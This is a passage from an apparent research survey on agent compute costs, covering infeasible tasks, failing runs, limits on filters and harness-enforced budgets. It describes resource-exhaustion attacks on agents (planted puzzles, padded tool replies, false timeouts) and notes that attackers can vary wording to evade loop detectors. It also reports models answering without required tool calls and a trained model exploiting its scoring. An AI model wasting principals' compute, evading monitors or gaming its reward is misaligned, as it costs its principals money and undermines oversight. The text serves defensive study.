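Models that went ahead with an infeasible task didn't always run for long. Cheng and colleagues report that models often completed such tasks correctly, perhaps because they had memorised the answers from public test sets. But for each model, the number of successes in their table equals the number of false continues. These runs can't all have succeeded, because the paper also gives the average cost of runs that continued and failed. The table probably counts every false continue. When the researchers read 100 of these cases,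 they found that in 91 the model had answered directly, without calling any of the required tools. Many false continues in this study may therefore be unsupported answers rather than long loops.

Agents attempted fewer infeasible tasks when the work was split between a planner, which breaks the task down and lists what it needs, and an executor, which carries out the plan. The eight pairs tested went ahead on about 12% of infeasible tasks on average, compared with 49% for the nine models working alone. The best pair went ahead on only 2.6%. The choice of planner mattered much more than the choice of executor. Listing the necessary tools in advance probably reveals that one is missing before the agent starts. These rates cover only infeasible tasks, so a planner that also rejected feasible tasks could still have a low rate.

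Larger models weren't consistently better at stopping. The failure rate fell with size among the Qwen3.5 models but rose between the 70-billion and 405-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1, where the larger model was more likely to try alternatives. Extra reasoning lowered the failure rate by 14.6 points in two Qwen models but raised it by 4.7 points in the largest one, which tended to suggest outside services to the user rather than say it lacked the tool.

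### Recognizing a failing run

Many tasks look feasible at the start and go wrong later. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents notice when this happens. They recorded complete runs by five models with no budget imposed. For each turn, they then showed the same model everything up to that point and asked it to predict a range for the resources it would need to finish or declare the task impossible. Because the runs were already recorded, answering these questions did not add to the resources counted for the task.

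The tasks were solving Sokoban puzzles (pushing boxes around a grid), answering questions that required several searches, fixing real software bugs, and managing a simulated warehouse. In the first three, the resource used was the model's own compute. In the warehouse, the agent also had to stay within limits on money, time and storage space.

In runs that eventually failed, the models still predicted success more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget, and that figure fell sharply only in the last fifth of the run. In all twenty combinations of model and task, the models underestimated the remaining cost more often than they overestimated it. Performance on a task correlated only weakly (about 0.35) with the ability to predict its cost. On the search questions, Claude Opus 4.7 gave the most correct answers (75.8%), but the true cost fell inside its predicted range only 23.1%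 of the time, compared with 36.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Lin and colleagues then calculated what would have happened if each run had ended when the model first predicted that the task was impossible. This rule can cause a *false abort*, which stops a run that would have succeeded, or a *false continue*, which prolongs a run that can't succeed. In the table, the false-abort rate is the share of predictions made during successful runs that wrongly classed the task as impossible.

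| Model | Failed runs stopped early | Tokens saved on failed runs | False-abort rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 124 of 215 | 64.1% | 6.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 123 of 221 | 55.7% | 2.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 101 of 183 | 49.6% | 3.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 140 of 306 | 38.8% | 4.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 62 of 169 | 28.2% | 2.2% |

Stopping early would have saved between 28% and 64% of the tokens used on failed runs and lowered the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. These savings are consistent with the finding that models recognize failure late, because the rule ends a run after a single prediction of failure. It can therefore stop many runs early even if most early predictions are optimistic.

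The savings were largest in the warehouse and on software bugs, smaller on Sokoban, and close to zero on the search questions, where most models finished within about four turns. The warehouse task has no natural pass mark, so the researchers set targets, half of which were reachable. Judging by the success rates on the other tasks, the warehouse accounted for between a fifth and two fifths of each model's failed runs. The calculation also leaves out the compute used to get a prediction from the model at every turn. Caching would reduce that compute, but the predictions could still cancel much of the saving on short runs.

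Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on the value of a success relative to the cost of a run. If a run costs ten cents and a correct result is worth $100, losing two successes in a hundred runs costs $200, while saving every token on those runs would save only $10. If each run costs $50, the same rule could easily save more than the $200 it loses.

Lin and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to make these predictions on Sokoban. Training on example predictions raised its accuracy from 25.5% to about 90% at telling feasible cases from impossible ones. They conclude that the model already had the ability and mainly needed calibration. That may be too generous, because when most runs fail, a predictor can score well by always answering "impossible". The much larger Qwen3-235B solved only 7% of the Sokoban puzzles, so that answer would be correct for about 93% of its runs.

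Predicting the cost was harder. The true cost fell inside the small model's range 10.5% of the time before training, and 47% after training on examples and then reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs. Wider ranges are more likely to contain the true cost, and very wide ones did so more than 90% of the time, but they were too vague to be much use. Reinforcement learning without the initial examples failed completely. The model either called every task impossible or exploited the scoring with badly formatted answers.

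The training carried over poorly to other tasks, where models kept only 17 to 36% of their score. On software bugs, the task closest to commercial use, the trained model judged feasibility correctly 28.9% of the time.

### Judging results useless and continuing anyway

*Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) shows that agents that keep searching after bad results have often recognized that the results are bad. The agents in the study had up to eight actions to answer questions that required two facts, using a tool that searched ten paragraphs. The researchers made the tool fail by replacing its results with paragraphs from other questions. In some runs it failed throughout, in others it recovered after one to three bad results, and in others it worked at first or never failed, so giving up immediately was not always right.

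After each result, the researchers asked the agent whether it was useful, using a separate copy of the conversation so the question wouldn't affect the run. The agents called a failing tool's results useless 97 to 100% of the time, but most of them kept searching. After five useless results in a row, Qwen3-8B answered only 1 of 292 questions, and five of the seven agents answered at most 7%. Claude Haiku 4.5 got five useless results in a row on 284 questions. When forced to answer at that point, it got 114 right from what it already knew, but it answered only one when not forced.

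The original instructions didn't mention the limit of eight actions or that an unanswered question would count as wrong. When the researchers added both facts, three small models with 7 or 8 billion parameters started answering, but mostly with their last permitted action. When the researchers doubled the limit to sixteen, these models moved their answers from the eighth action to the sixteenth and made roughly twice as many tool calls on a failing source, without getting more questions right. Qwen3-32B, a larger model, made 46% more calls, also without getting more right.

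To separate the effect of evidence from the effect of time, Zhang and colleagues compared decisions made at the same step:

Δ = P(answers, if every result so far was judged useless) − P(answers, if the latest was judged useless but an earlier one useful).

Δ is positive for an agent that stops because useless results have piled up, and zero for one that stops after a certain number of steps. The four open models scored between −0.11 and −0.02 without help. A negative Δ can be partly reasonable, because an agent that has already found something useful has more reason to answer. But in a further analysis that accounted for this, each additional useless result made the small models very slightly less likely to answer.

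Giving the agents a written rule to answer after five useless results, or a running count of those results, helped only a little. Neither reliably made them stop based on what they had found. Claude Sonnet 5 was the only agent that did so to some extent without prompting, but it still used up all its actions on 45% of the questions where it had judged five results in a row useless.

The change that worked consistently was in the harness, which allowed the agent only to answer once it had judged five results in a row useless. This raised the success rate, averaged over all failure patterns, by 2.6 to 9.7 percentage points in the four open models and Claude Haiku 4.5. For most models tested, doubling the budget no longer delayed the answer. A simple program that checked how many words a result shared with the question worked about as well as the agent's own judgment, but the unrelated paragraphs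 in this experiment were unusually easy to recognize. When the researchers used misleading paragraphs on the right topic, the agents called them useless 76 to 97% of the time and still usually continued.

An agent can also stop too soon. With its reasoning mode on, Qwen3-32B answered from memory on 97% of the questions where the tool never worked, up from 11%. But when the tool recovered after two bad results, the model answered before seeing any real result on 47% of questions. The researchers chose the harness's threshold of five for tools that recover after at most three failures. When recovery took longer, the harness's rule also sometimes ended the search just before the tool began to work.

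## Telling a hard task from an impossible or hostile one

An agent that has used a million tokens without finishing may be close to a result, attempting something impossible, or doing work its principal never wanted. A filter that identified impossible and unwanted tasks before the agent started would save the most compute, but there are good reasons to think no filter can identify them all.

### Four classes of expensive work

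A task is *hard but solvable* if the agent can complete it with the information, tools and permissions it has, and the result justifies the cost. A task is *infeasible* if the agent can't complete it with those resources, however long it works. Work is *hostile* if someone deliberately imposes it on the agent against the interests of the principal who pays for it. A task is *legitimate but not worth its cost* if the principal wants the result and the agent could produce it, but it would cost more than the principal would knowingly pay.

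These classes can overlap because feasibility depends on the task and the agent's tools, while hostility depends on who wanted the work done. A planted puzzle is hostile whether it is easy, hard or impossible.

Whether a task is worth its cost depends on what the principal wants. In September 2026, OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about fluid motion that carries a $1 million prize. The run took about 88 hours and 130 billion output tokens, according to OpenAI figures quoted in Willison (2026), *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*. Those tokens would cost $6.5 million at GPT-6 Astra's list price, although OpenAI used an unreleased model whose real cost may differ. At that price, the run would have lost money for anyone who only wanted the prize, but OpenAI wanted to evaluate its new model on famous problems and probably considered the money well spent.

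### The argument that no filter can sort them all

Some computations never end. For example, a program can check the even numbers above 2 in order and stop only when it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. If Goldbach's conjecture is true, no such number exists and the program runs forever. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (2025) describes a tiny version of this program for a Turing machine, a simple abstract computer, with only 25 internal states.

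The second premise is that no general procedure can decide, for every program and input, whether the program will end. Alan Turing published a proof of an equivalent result in 1937. The modern version assumes that such a procedure, *H*, exists and uses it to build a program *D*. Given the text of any program *p*, *D* uses *H* to find out whether *p* ends when it receives its own text as input, and then does the opposite:

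*D*(*p*) ends if and only if *H* predicts that *p*(*p*) never ends.

When *D* is given its own text, it loops forever if *H* predicts that it will end, and ends if *H* predicts that it will loop forever. *H* is wrong in both cases, so *H* can't exist.

The third premise is that someone can give an agent any computation. An agent with a command line can run whatever program a user supplies, and the user can ask for the program's output. A filter that correctly sorted all such requests into feasible and infeasible ones would be the impossible procedure *H*. Any filter that classifies every request must therefore misclassify some.

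Adding a time limit makes the question answerable. A filter can find out whether a program will finish within a million steps by running it for a million steps. But no filter can always get the right answer in half a million, because a program like *D* could call that filter on itself and still have time to do the opposite of what it predicted. In the worst case, then, a perfectly reliable filter uses about as much compute as the work it was meant to avoid.

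### Ordinary tasks and average-case prediction

Real tasks are not arbitrary programs, and the proof shows only that every filter fails on some input, not that it fails often. An agent without a payment tool could still recognize that it can't make a payment, although the models that Cheng and colleagues tested often went ahead anyway.

*The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one* (Hamkins and Miasnikov, 2013) proves that, for a common type of Turing machine, a quick procedure can decide the halting problem for nearly all programs, with the share approaching 100% as the programs get larger. The proof relies on the machine's tape having a left-hand end, which a random program nearly always runs off before doing anything interesting. It doesn't work if the tape is infinite in both directions. An "almost all" result is useful only if the tasks a system receives resemble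 the ones the result covers, and attackers and mathematicians both choose tasks from the difficult remainder.

Mathematicians can sometimes settle the difficult cases too. The same Busy Beaver paper reports an analysis of 181,385,789 small machines, which proved that any five-state machine that stops when started on a blank tape does so within 47,176,870 steps. That number is a perfect cap for these machines, because any still running after it will never stop. No general procedure can calculate the equivalent number for every size of machine, because such a procedure would solve the halting problem.

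Forecasts made before a run are poor, though a provider can accept some mistakes if a filter saves more than it loses overall. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) had eight models predict how many tokens they would need to fix 500 real software bugs. The correlation between predicted and actual use was at most 0.39, and all the models tended to guess too low.

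Forecasts of token use improve once the agent has started. *TokenCast* (Ouyang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) trains a small statistical model that updates its forecast as a run proceeds, without extra calls to a language model. Its average error was 2.2% higher than the best rival method's before a run, but 27.8% lower when predicting the remaining token use during one. In a replay of recorded runs, budgets based on these forecasts used 21.3% fewer tokens than a fixed budget while letting the same share of runs finish. These results favor checks during a run over a filter at the start. But TokenCast predicts only how many tokens a run will use, so it can't distinguish a long run that will succeed from one that will fail.

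### Metering instead of predicting

A system can also charge for each step, so that it doesn't need to determine whether a task will ever finish. Ethereum is a blockchain network that runs programs submitted by its users, some of which might loop forever. Ethereum (2014) described a design where the sender sets the maximum number of steps they will pay for, and the network takes the whole fee in advance. Each step then uses one unit of "gas". If the program ends early, the sender gets the unused part back. If the gas runs out, the network reverses everything the program did but keeps the fee. This limits how much computation a program can use, even if there is no way to know whether it would ever have ended.

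The same idea would bound an agent's cost, but without some of the advantages it has on Ethereum. The network can undo a failed program's changes, but an agent can't unsend an email. Ethereum also makes senders pay for their own endless loops. Someone who plants a puzzle for an agent spends someone else's money, so metering limits the damage without discouraging the attack. The principal still has to choose the maximum, and if it is slightly too low for a hard proof, they may pay for nearly all the work and get nothing.

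### Signals and where they fail

Running time is the easiest signal to measure. *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that Claude took 11 days to turn the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into computer-checked code. A one-day alarm would have interrupted that work but missed the accounting agent that ran up $50,000 in under an hour.

Comparing a run's length with the normal length for its task is of limited help, because runs of the same task vary widely. Bai and colleagues ran each model four times on each bug. The most expensive run typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest, and the gap reached 30-fold. Human estimates of difficulty also predicted token use poorly. Of the bugs that experts thought a developer could fix in under 15 minutes, 6.7% took more tokens than the average bug rated at over an hour.

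Repetition is more informative, since the expensive runs in that study viewed and edited the same files much more often. But even on bugs that all eight models fixed, about half of the less efficient models' file actions were repeats. Good debugging also involves repetition, such as running the same test after every edit. An attacker who knows that a system looks for repetition can vary the wording of each tool reply to avoid detection.

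A monitor could instead look for work unrelated to the request, such as a sudoku in the middle of a summary. This fails when the planted text resembles the assigned work, as in the attacks on guardrails. It can also flag good work, because hard problems often need tools from unexpected places. The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, a statement about whole numbers, depends on elliptic curves and modular forms. A monitor without expert knowledge might well have classed these as a distraction.

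An instruction's source is probably the best signal of a planted puzzle, because the harness can usually trace text to the principal or to a web page. But outside text also contains instructions that an agent should follow, such as the build steps in a README file. The source doesn't help when the request itself is hostile, as when a stranger abuses a company's chatbot, or when a principal sincerely asks for something impossible.

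Lack of progress can indicate either an accident or an attack, but it is the hardest sign to measure. A programmer can count passing tests, although a necessary redesign may break many before it fixes any. A proof may offer nothing similar to count, and a hostile tool can fake progress. In Bai and colleagues' study, models generally used more tokens on the bugs that all of them failed to fix than on those that all of them fixed. The difference was under half a million tokens for GPT-5 and about 2 million for Kimi-K2, so a token threshold tuned on one model could be wrong for another.

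### Whose purpose the work serves

Hostility is easier to define by whose purpose the work serves than by how long it takes. One sudoku in Kumar and colleagues' experiments used about 21,000 reasoning tokens, which would cost 84 cents at GPT-6.2 Astra's output price. If a user asks for the solution, the 84 cents buys what they wanted, though a short program could solve the puzzle for much less. If the same sudoku is hidden in a web page that the user wants summarised, the money is wasted. The puzzle and the computation are identical in both cases, so even a powerful filter can't tell them apart unless it also has the user's request.

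This definition allows long work that the principal wants, and it can identify a planted puzzle before the agent starts working on it. Its main difficulty is that nobody can read an author's purpose from a text. A more practical test is whether the principal's request requires the work. Suppose a website makes every visitor's computer do a small calculation before showing a page. The calculation serves the site's purpose, but the user's task also requires it, so the agent should do it.

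Some cases are unclear, such as a badly designed search tool that creates extra work without helping anyone. Principals can also be vague about what they want, and an agent asked to fix one bug may be right to spend an hour on a related one. A company with a public chatbot has to decide which uses by strangers it is willing to pay for.

Purpose is a better basis than cost for deciding which text an agent should ignore, though cost is better for deciding when to check on a run. Defining an attack by length avoids having to judge purpose, because anyone can count tokens and the bill is the same whoever benefits. That is a good reason to limit spending, but it doesn't justify treating a long proof as an attack.

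### An open problem and an impossible test

The Riemann hypothesis is a difficult case for any system that declines unpromising work. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that several independent proof-checkers confirmed it.

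Almost any forecast would have been a reason not to attempt the Riemann Hypothesis. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that a forecasting site still predicted a proof around 2035, and that Claude itself put the chance of one within a 40-day window at 0.05%. Past failure would also have been misleading. OpenAI's September effort covered all the Millennium Prize problems then open, including this one, but OpenAI announced a solution only to Navier–Stokes. Even an attempt with a 0.05% chance of success is worth making if success is worth more than 2,000 times the cost.

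Alpöge's timeline runs from October 6, when OpenAI announced a related result, to November 16. Alpöge was also choosing directions and connecting ideas during those six weeks, so they don't measure how long Claude ran unattended.

The wording of the task also matters. *The Halting Probability Omega* points out that the hypothesis is true exactly when a program searching for a counterexample never stops. *A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory* (2016) encoded the question in a machine with 5,372 states, and later work reduced that to 744. The new proof settles whether these machines ever stop. An agent told to settle the question therefore had a hard but solvable task, but telling it to search until it found a counterexample would have made the task infeasible. Nobody could have learned this by watching the search, because every step would have looked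 the same.

A test suite that can never pass is a more ordinary problem. Suppose one test requires a function to return 0 for an empty list and another requires an error. A developer who hasn't noticed the conflict asks an agent to make all the tests pass. A check for hostility correctly finds none, and the log shows the same cycle of edits and failures as a difficult bug. But the agent can prove the task is impossible by comparing the two tests, which takes far less work than another hundred edits. Letting the agent change the tests would make the task possible, but it would also change what the developer asked for.

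### When hostile requests are rare

Even when a detector is accurate, most of the requests it stops can be legitimate. Suppose 1 request in 1,000 is hostile, and a detector catches 95% of hostile requests but also flags 1% of legitimate ones. Out of 100,000 requests, 100 are hostile and the detector catches 95 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 legitimate ones. If a system stops every flagged request, only 8.7% of the requests it stops are hostile.

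The result depends heavily on how common attacks are. If 1 request in 100 were hostile, the same detector would stop about as many legitimate requests as hostile ones, but at 1 in 10,000, it would stop 105 legitimate requests for each hostile one.

A check with a 1% false-alarm rate overall may also have a much higher rate on the hard tasks that most resemble attacks. The checks that Liu and colleagues tried flagged 1.6% of ReasoningBomb's puzzles and 1.1% of genuine competition problems. On a mathematics service where 1 request in 1,000 was such an attack, these checks would stop nearly 700 genuine problems for each attack they stopped.

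Stopping every request that the original detector flags is worthwhile only if a hostile request wastes more than about ten and a half times the loss from wrongly stopping a legitimate one. For a planted puzzle, the system can often take a milder step, such as ignoring the suspicious passage and continuing with the user's task. A false alarm then does much less harm, if the task didn't need the passage.

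## Limits enforced outside the model

No filter can reliably tell which tasks will use too much compute before they start, but a harness can limit the resources each task uses. It can count tokens, calls, seconds and dollars regardless of what the model writes, and refuse the next call when a count gets too high. Because these limits measure different things, a run that uses too much compute can stay under one limit while far exceeding another.

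| Limit | What it stops | What gets through | Cost to legitimate users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output limit per call | An endless answer | Many calls just under the limit | Long files and answers end abruptly |
| Effort setting | Some unnecessary reasoning | Extra turns and bulky tool replies | Worse answers to hard questions |
| Step limit | An endless loop | A few very expensive steps | Long jobs end unfinished |
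| Time limit | Stalled tools and slow loops | Fast parallel spending | Slow but sound work ends early |
| Rate limit | Floods of requests | A few very expensive requests | Waiting at busy times |
| Quota | Use beyond an allowance | One run that takes the whole allowance | No service until the quota resets |
| Spending cap | Spending beyond a fixed sum | Any waste below that sum | Good runs end just short of a result |
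| Depth and thread limits | Sub-agents that keep multiplying | A long series of sub-agents | Less parallel work |
| Loop detector | Repeated calls and errors | Loops that vary their wording | False alarms on repeated tests |
| Isolation | Delays to other users | The full cost of the heavy request | Reserved machines stand idle |

### Effort, steps and time

An effort setting influences how much a model reasons but doesn't cap it. A setting such as "low" reduces the number of tokens a model is likely to use, but isn't tied to a fixed number. OpenAI's *Subagents*, a guide to its coding agent Codex, recommends low effort for simple tasks where speed matters most and high effort for tracing complex logic. A Codex sub-agent with no setting of its own inherits its parent's, and at the highest level, Ultra, ChatGPT can start sub-agents without being asked, according to OpenAI. Choosing Ultra can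 therefore increase both the compute each agent uses and the number of agents.

Step limits are a poor substitute for a spending limit. Khan ran a retry loop in three agent frameworks that limit steps or turns, and compared the spending with a budget of about half a cent. With the most verbose provider, spending reached nearly 14 times that budget. The frameworks offer no guarantee on spending, but Khan's catalogue of overruns shows that developers rely on step limits to control it.

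Sub-agents weaken a step limit further. In LibreChat, an open-source chat program that can run agents, each sub-agent gets the same number of steps as the agent that started it, according to its *Agents Endpoint Object Structure*. An agent limited to 100 steps can start eight sub-agents, for a total of up to 900 steps. LibreChat also has no maximum step limit unless an administrator sets one.

Time limits work best on single tools. Codex by default waits 60 seconds for a tool on an outside server, which keeps a dead connection from stalling the run, though the agent may then retry. A time limit on the whole run controls cost poorly, since even a one-hour limit would have stopped the $50,000 accounting agent too late.

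A harness can also limit how much of each tool reply it keeps. OpenAI's *示例配置*, a sample configuration file for Codex, shows a limit of 12,000 tokens. In the earlier hundred-turn example with a 125,000-token research paper, that limit would cut the extra reading from 11.25 million tokens to about 1.1 million. However, the harness might remove the passage the agent needed.

### Quotas and shared machines

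A rate limit counts requests, so it does little against a single request that uses a lot of compute. Ten ThinkTrap prompts a minute were enough to cripple a small server. A token quota limits the total, but one run can use up whatever the user has left. Vaughan (2026), in *Rollout Token Budgets and Multi-Agent Delegation*, an independent guide to Codex, describes a bug report in which the software logged 632 concurrent session entries within one second and the user's weekly allowance drained 20 to 50 times faster than with a single agent. At that rate, an allowance that would last a single agent a week is gone in about three to eight hours, and the user's other work has to wait for the reset.

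Isolation protects other users rather than the person paying. An operator can give each customer a separate queue or reserve some machines for short requests. *Serve Now or Improve Later?* (Wei, Qian and colleagues, 2026) measured what happens without isolation, when user requests share a graphics processor with heavy background work. Raising the background share from 10% to 25% increased late or failed requests in all four set-ups tested. At 50%, between 38% and 84% of requests were late or failed.

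Stopping the heavy work doesn't always help immediately. In the same study, starting a serving process from scratch took about 70 seconds, versus half a second if it had stayed in memory. The background load was synthetic computation and model training, so the figures don't apply directly to long answers, which share a process that is already running. They do suggest reserving capacity before a queue forms.

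### Alerts, caps and the timing of the check

When spending passes a threshold, a cap ends the run automatically, while an alert only notifies an operator, and the run continues until the operator acts. The accounting agent spent more than $800 a minute on average, so an operator who took ten minutes to respond to an alert would have lost another $8,000. A cap that relied on day-old billing records would not have stopped the agent any sooner.

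Many caps check spending after each call, which means the last call can go over. If the cap is *B*, the harness has *k* calls running at once and no call can cost more than *q*, the total can reach almost

*B* + *kq*.

One answer at GPT-6 Astra's output limit costs $6.40, so nine agents working in parallel could overshoot by about $58 on output alone.

A check before the call can prevent this, provided it also counts calls that are still running. Let *S* be the money already spent and *P* the amount set aside for calls in progress. The harness allows the next call, which can cost at most *q*, only if

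*S* + *P* + *q* ≤ *B*.

As long as no call uses more than the amount reserved for it, the total can't exceed the budget *B*. But the harness has to reserve the most that each call could use, so it will refuse some calls that would have fit within the budget.

### Reserving the cost of each call

Khan built budget software that works this way. It estimates the size of the input from the length of the request, adds the maximum output, reserves the cost of both, and refunds the unused part when the call ends. On a retry loop with a two-cent budget, Khan's software never went over, while two tools that count cost after each call and the step limits of three frameworks went over in all 30 runs.

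A second experiment tested three sub-agents drawing on one budget at the same time. Each call cost 23 thousandths of a cent, and the software reserved 31.

| How the sub-agents share the budget | Budget | Calls allowed | Units spent | Runs over budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One counter, no lock | 60 | 3 of 3 | 69 | 30 of 30 |
| One counter with a lock | 60 | 1 of 3 | 23 | 0 of 30 |
| Split into three equal parts | 60 | 0 of 3 | 0 | 0 of 30 |
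| Split into three equal parts | 100 | 3 of 3 | 69 | 0 of 30 |

Without a lock, all three sub-agents check the counter before any of them records its spending, so each finds enough money and goes ahead. A lock makes checking and reserving a single step, so no other agent can check the counter in between. Khan's 30 runs were nearly identical because they used a temperature of 0, so they demonstrate the mechanism but don't measure how often it causes trouble in practice. In a separate test with 160 more varied runs, the software neither overspent nor wrongly refused a call.

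The safe arrangements refused calls that would have fit within the budget. Splitting 60 units three ways left each sub-agent with 20, too few to reserve a call, so nothing ran. With the lock, one call ran and two were refused, although 37 units remained after the refund, enough to reserve another call.

For a single agent, a four-line Python counter using the same estimates did just as well as Khan's software. The advantage of Khan's software, which is written in Rust, is that the compiler rejects any program that copies a budget or spends it twice. A careful programmer can get the same result with a lock, but might forget to add one, whereas the compiler's check can't be left out by accident.

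The guarantee depends on the estimates. Khan's default method reserved 6.2 times the actual cost on average, with a median of 2.5. Asking the provider for an exact token count cut this to about 1.0 to 1.1 times, but added one to two seconds to each call. In a trial with Rig, a Rust agent framework, a five-cent cap allowed 22 of 40 tasks and refused the other 18, though only 4.04 cents had been spent.

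Hidden reasoning can void the guarantee. Khan's calculation assumes that the provider never bills for more output than the limit set in the request. Khan reports that this assumption fails for reasoning models, because the limit doesn't cover their hidden tokens. For these models, Khan recommends using the provider's own reasoning controls as the main defense and the budget software as a backup. The guarantee would hold if the provider's output limit also counted reasoning tokens.

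### A budget for each verified step

*Bounded Autonomy* (November 2026) describes a more elaborate system for businesses whose agents handle routine requests, such as changing a flight. The paper calls the system "trust-anchored" because every decision about money depends on software and records that neither the agent nor an attacker can alter. A trusted program, the Host, divides the task into a fixed set of subtasks before the run starts. All model and tool calls go through a part of the Host called the Gateway, which reserves tokens before each model call.

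Each subtask gets one budget, and the agent can't get another by retrying, changing its plan or renaming the subtask. The Host sets the budget from past runs without attacks, using a high estimate of what the subtask needs plus a 2% margin. It releases the next subtask only after checking the business's own database to confirm that the previous one is complete, and doesn't accept a tool reply reporting success as proof.

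The Gateway also detects loops. It suspends a subtask when it finds identical calls, repeated errors and a lack of change in the verified records. An attacker can't easily fake a change in those records because only the business controls them.

A suspended subtask can draw on a recovery pool, which holds 10% of the total budget and allows at most three attempts in the whole run. Before a retry, the Host determines which actions have already taken effect, so the agent doesn't issue the same refund twice.

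The researchers compared this system with an agent that had the same list of subtasks but none of the budgets or checks. They simulated three attacks on 127 test tasks. The first inserted up to four 128-kilobyte messages into the agent's context, the second padded one tool reply with up to 512 kilobytes, and the third returned up to four false timeout errors. The table gives results at the highest intensity for agents running on a Qwen model.

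| Attack | Tokens per task without the defense | Tokens with it | Saving | Success without the defense | Success with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulky messages in the context | 274,700 | 212,800 | 22.5% | 57% | 43% |
| One huge tool reply | 912,800 | about 211,000 | 76.9% | — | 3 points lower |
| False timeouts | 218,300 | 207,200 | 5.1% | 43% | 48% |

Without an attack, the two agents completed the same share of tasks (76%) and used almost the same number of tokens. Under the bulky-message attack, the defended agent used fewer tokens but completed about 18 fewer tasks, so it used slightly more tokens per completed task than the undefended agent (about 495,000 compared with 482,000). Against false timeouts, it used fewer tokens per completed task (432,000 compared with 508,000). On a second model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the defense again saved tokens but lowered success at the highest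 intensity of both attacks.

These attacks were mild compared with many that researchers have tried on agents. The worst made the undefended agent use about five times as many tokens, and four short errors can't do much damage. The experiment doesn't show how the system would handle a tool that keeps triggering more work, although its hard limits should still hold.

Without the recovery pool, task success under the three attacks fell from 55–64% to 21–31%, averaged over all attack intensities. A budget that simply ended the task would therefore have helped the attacker by making many more tasks fail.

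The design also works only for tasks that someone can divide into checkable steps in advance, such as changing an airline booking, where the airline can look up whether the booking has changed. It doesn't work for an unsolved proof, because nobody can list the steps to verify before finding the proof.

### Four limits on returned text

Zhang and colleagues, in *Persistent Billable State*, apply their limits just before a tool's reply goes back into the model's context. At the middle of their three settings, the harness stops a run that exceeds any of four limits. The first caps the context at 20,000 tokens in a turn and 50,000 in the session. The second caps the context's growth at 10,000 tokens in one turn and at three times the size of the first prompt. The third stops an agent that uses tools on more than five turns in a row or makes too many calls. The fourth caps spending at ten cents.

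Together these limits stopped all 41 recorded attacks at every setting. The growth limit usually acted first, often on the second turn. The researchers then built seven traces to test each limit, including several that grew too slowly to trigger the growth limit. The other limits stopped those, and the most expensive trace cost 10.5 cents. These tests were replays, so the attacker couldn't respond to being stopped. Of 25 live attack sessions, the limits ended 23 before the next call, and the provider's own message-size limit ended the other two.

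The growth limit raised a false alarm in 2 of 1,050 harmless runs, but the harmless runs averaged about three turns. A coding agent could easily add 10,000 tokens by opening one long file. The limits on total size look even tighter, since two of three ordinary OpenClaw requests in the Clawdrain tests involved reading more than 50,000 tokens in total. Zhang and colleagues advise operators to choose their own thresholds.

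The fixed limit on consecutive tool use interrupted all 60 legitimate workflows of 8 to 12 steps, each at the sixth turn. When the researchers applied it only if the context was also growing suspiciously, it interrupted none of the 60, and the system still stopped all 41 attacks. The spending cap then ended seven of the workflows early.

One experiment compared a fixed cap of ten cents per run with a cap that rose to 13 and then 16 cents as the harness verified milestones. Agents completed 13 of 24 tasks under the fixed cap and 22 of 24 under the rising one. The rising cap increased the average cost per run from 9.9 to 11.3 cents but reduced the cost per completed task from about 18 cents to about 12.

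This doesn't prove that checking milestones caused the difference, since the second group could also spend more. A fixed cap of 16 cents might have let just as many tasks finish, but it would also have let a run that made no progress spend the full amount. The order of the tests mattered too, as agents under the fixed cap completed 4 of 12 tasks when they ran first and 9 of 12 when they ran second, with more of the text already cached. A dollar cap can therefore stop the same work at different points, depending on how much text is cached.

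Shortening old tool replies can also reduce costs. Deleting the replies made most tasks that depended on them fail, so the researchers used ordinary software to replace each reply with a short list of its facts. Agents then completed 10 of 12 such tasks with one provider and 11 of 12 with the other. On a separate set of tasks with padded replies, keeping the full text cost 21% to 30% more than keeping only the facts. The method works when a program can identify which facts matter, which is harder for a web page or an unfamiliar error.

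### What developers can switch on

Codex now has a token budget for a whole task, including its sub-agents. In September 2026, OpenAI's sample configuration still listed it as under development and off by default. According to Vaughan's *Codex CLI Rollout Token Budgets*, all agents in a session draw on one shared count of tokens. The model also receives the number of tokens remaining, so it can start to wrap up.

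Codex deducts tokens from this budget after each response is complete, and each agent finishes its current response before stopping. This avoids cutting off a response halfway, but every running agent can go over the budget by one response. A resumed session starts with a fresh budget, so a task resumed several times can use several times the budget.

According to Vaughan, the budget counts output and new input but not cached input. In the hundred-turn example with caching, cached text accounts for about $4.28 of the $6.36 reading cost. The budget would omit two thirds of that cost, and a larger share with more turns. A developer who needs a limit in dollars would have to add one elsewhere.

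Limits on sub-agents mostly control how many run at once. An earlier version of OpenAI's Codex documentation gave a default of six open threads and a nesting depth of one, so a sub-agent could not start its own. The documentation warned that greater depth could turn a broad instruction into repeated rounds of delegation. The newer settings table lists a limit on open threads but none on depth. OpenAI's *Agents*, for developers who build on the company's own service, likewise lists a switch for sub-agents and a limit on how many can run at once.

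A limit on simultaneous sub-agents slows spending but doesn't cap it, because a new one can start whenever another finishes. Six sub-agents running at a time could still eventually complete the 826 child tasks in the $78,000 Codex case. A depth limit caps the total number of agents if each can start only a few others. Kno2gether, a third-party guide, reports that Anthropic's Claude Code has allowed five levels of sub-agents since June 2026. In the earlier example, where each agent starts three more, five levels would allow all 364 agents, and one level would allow only four.

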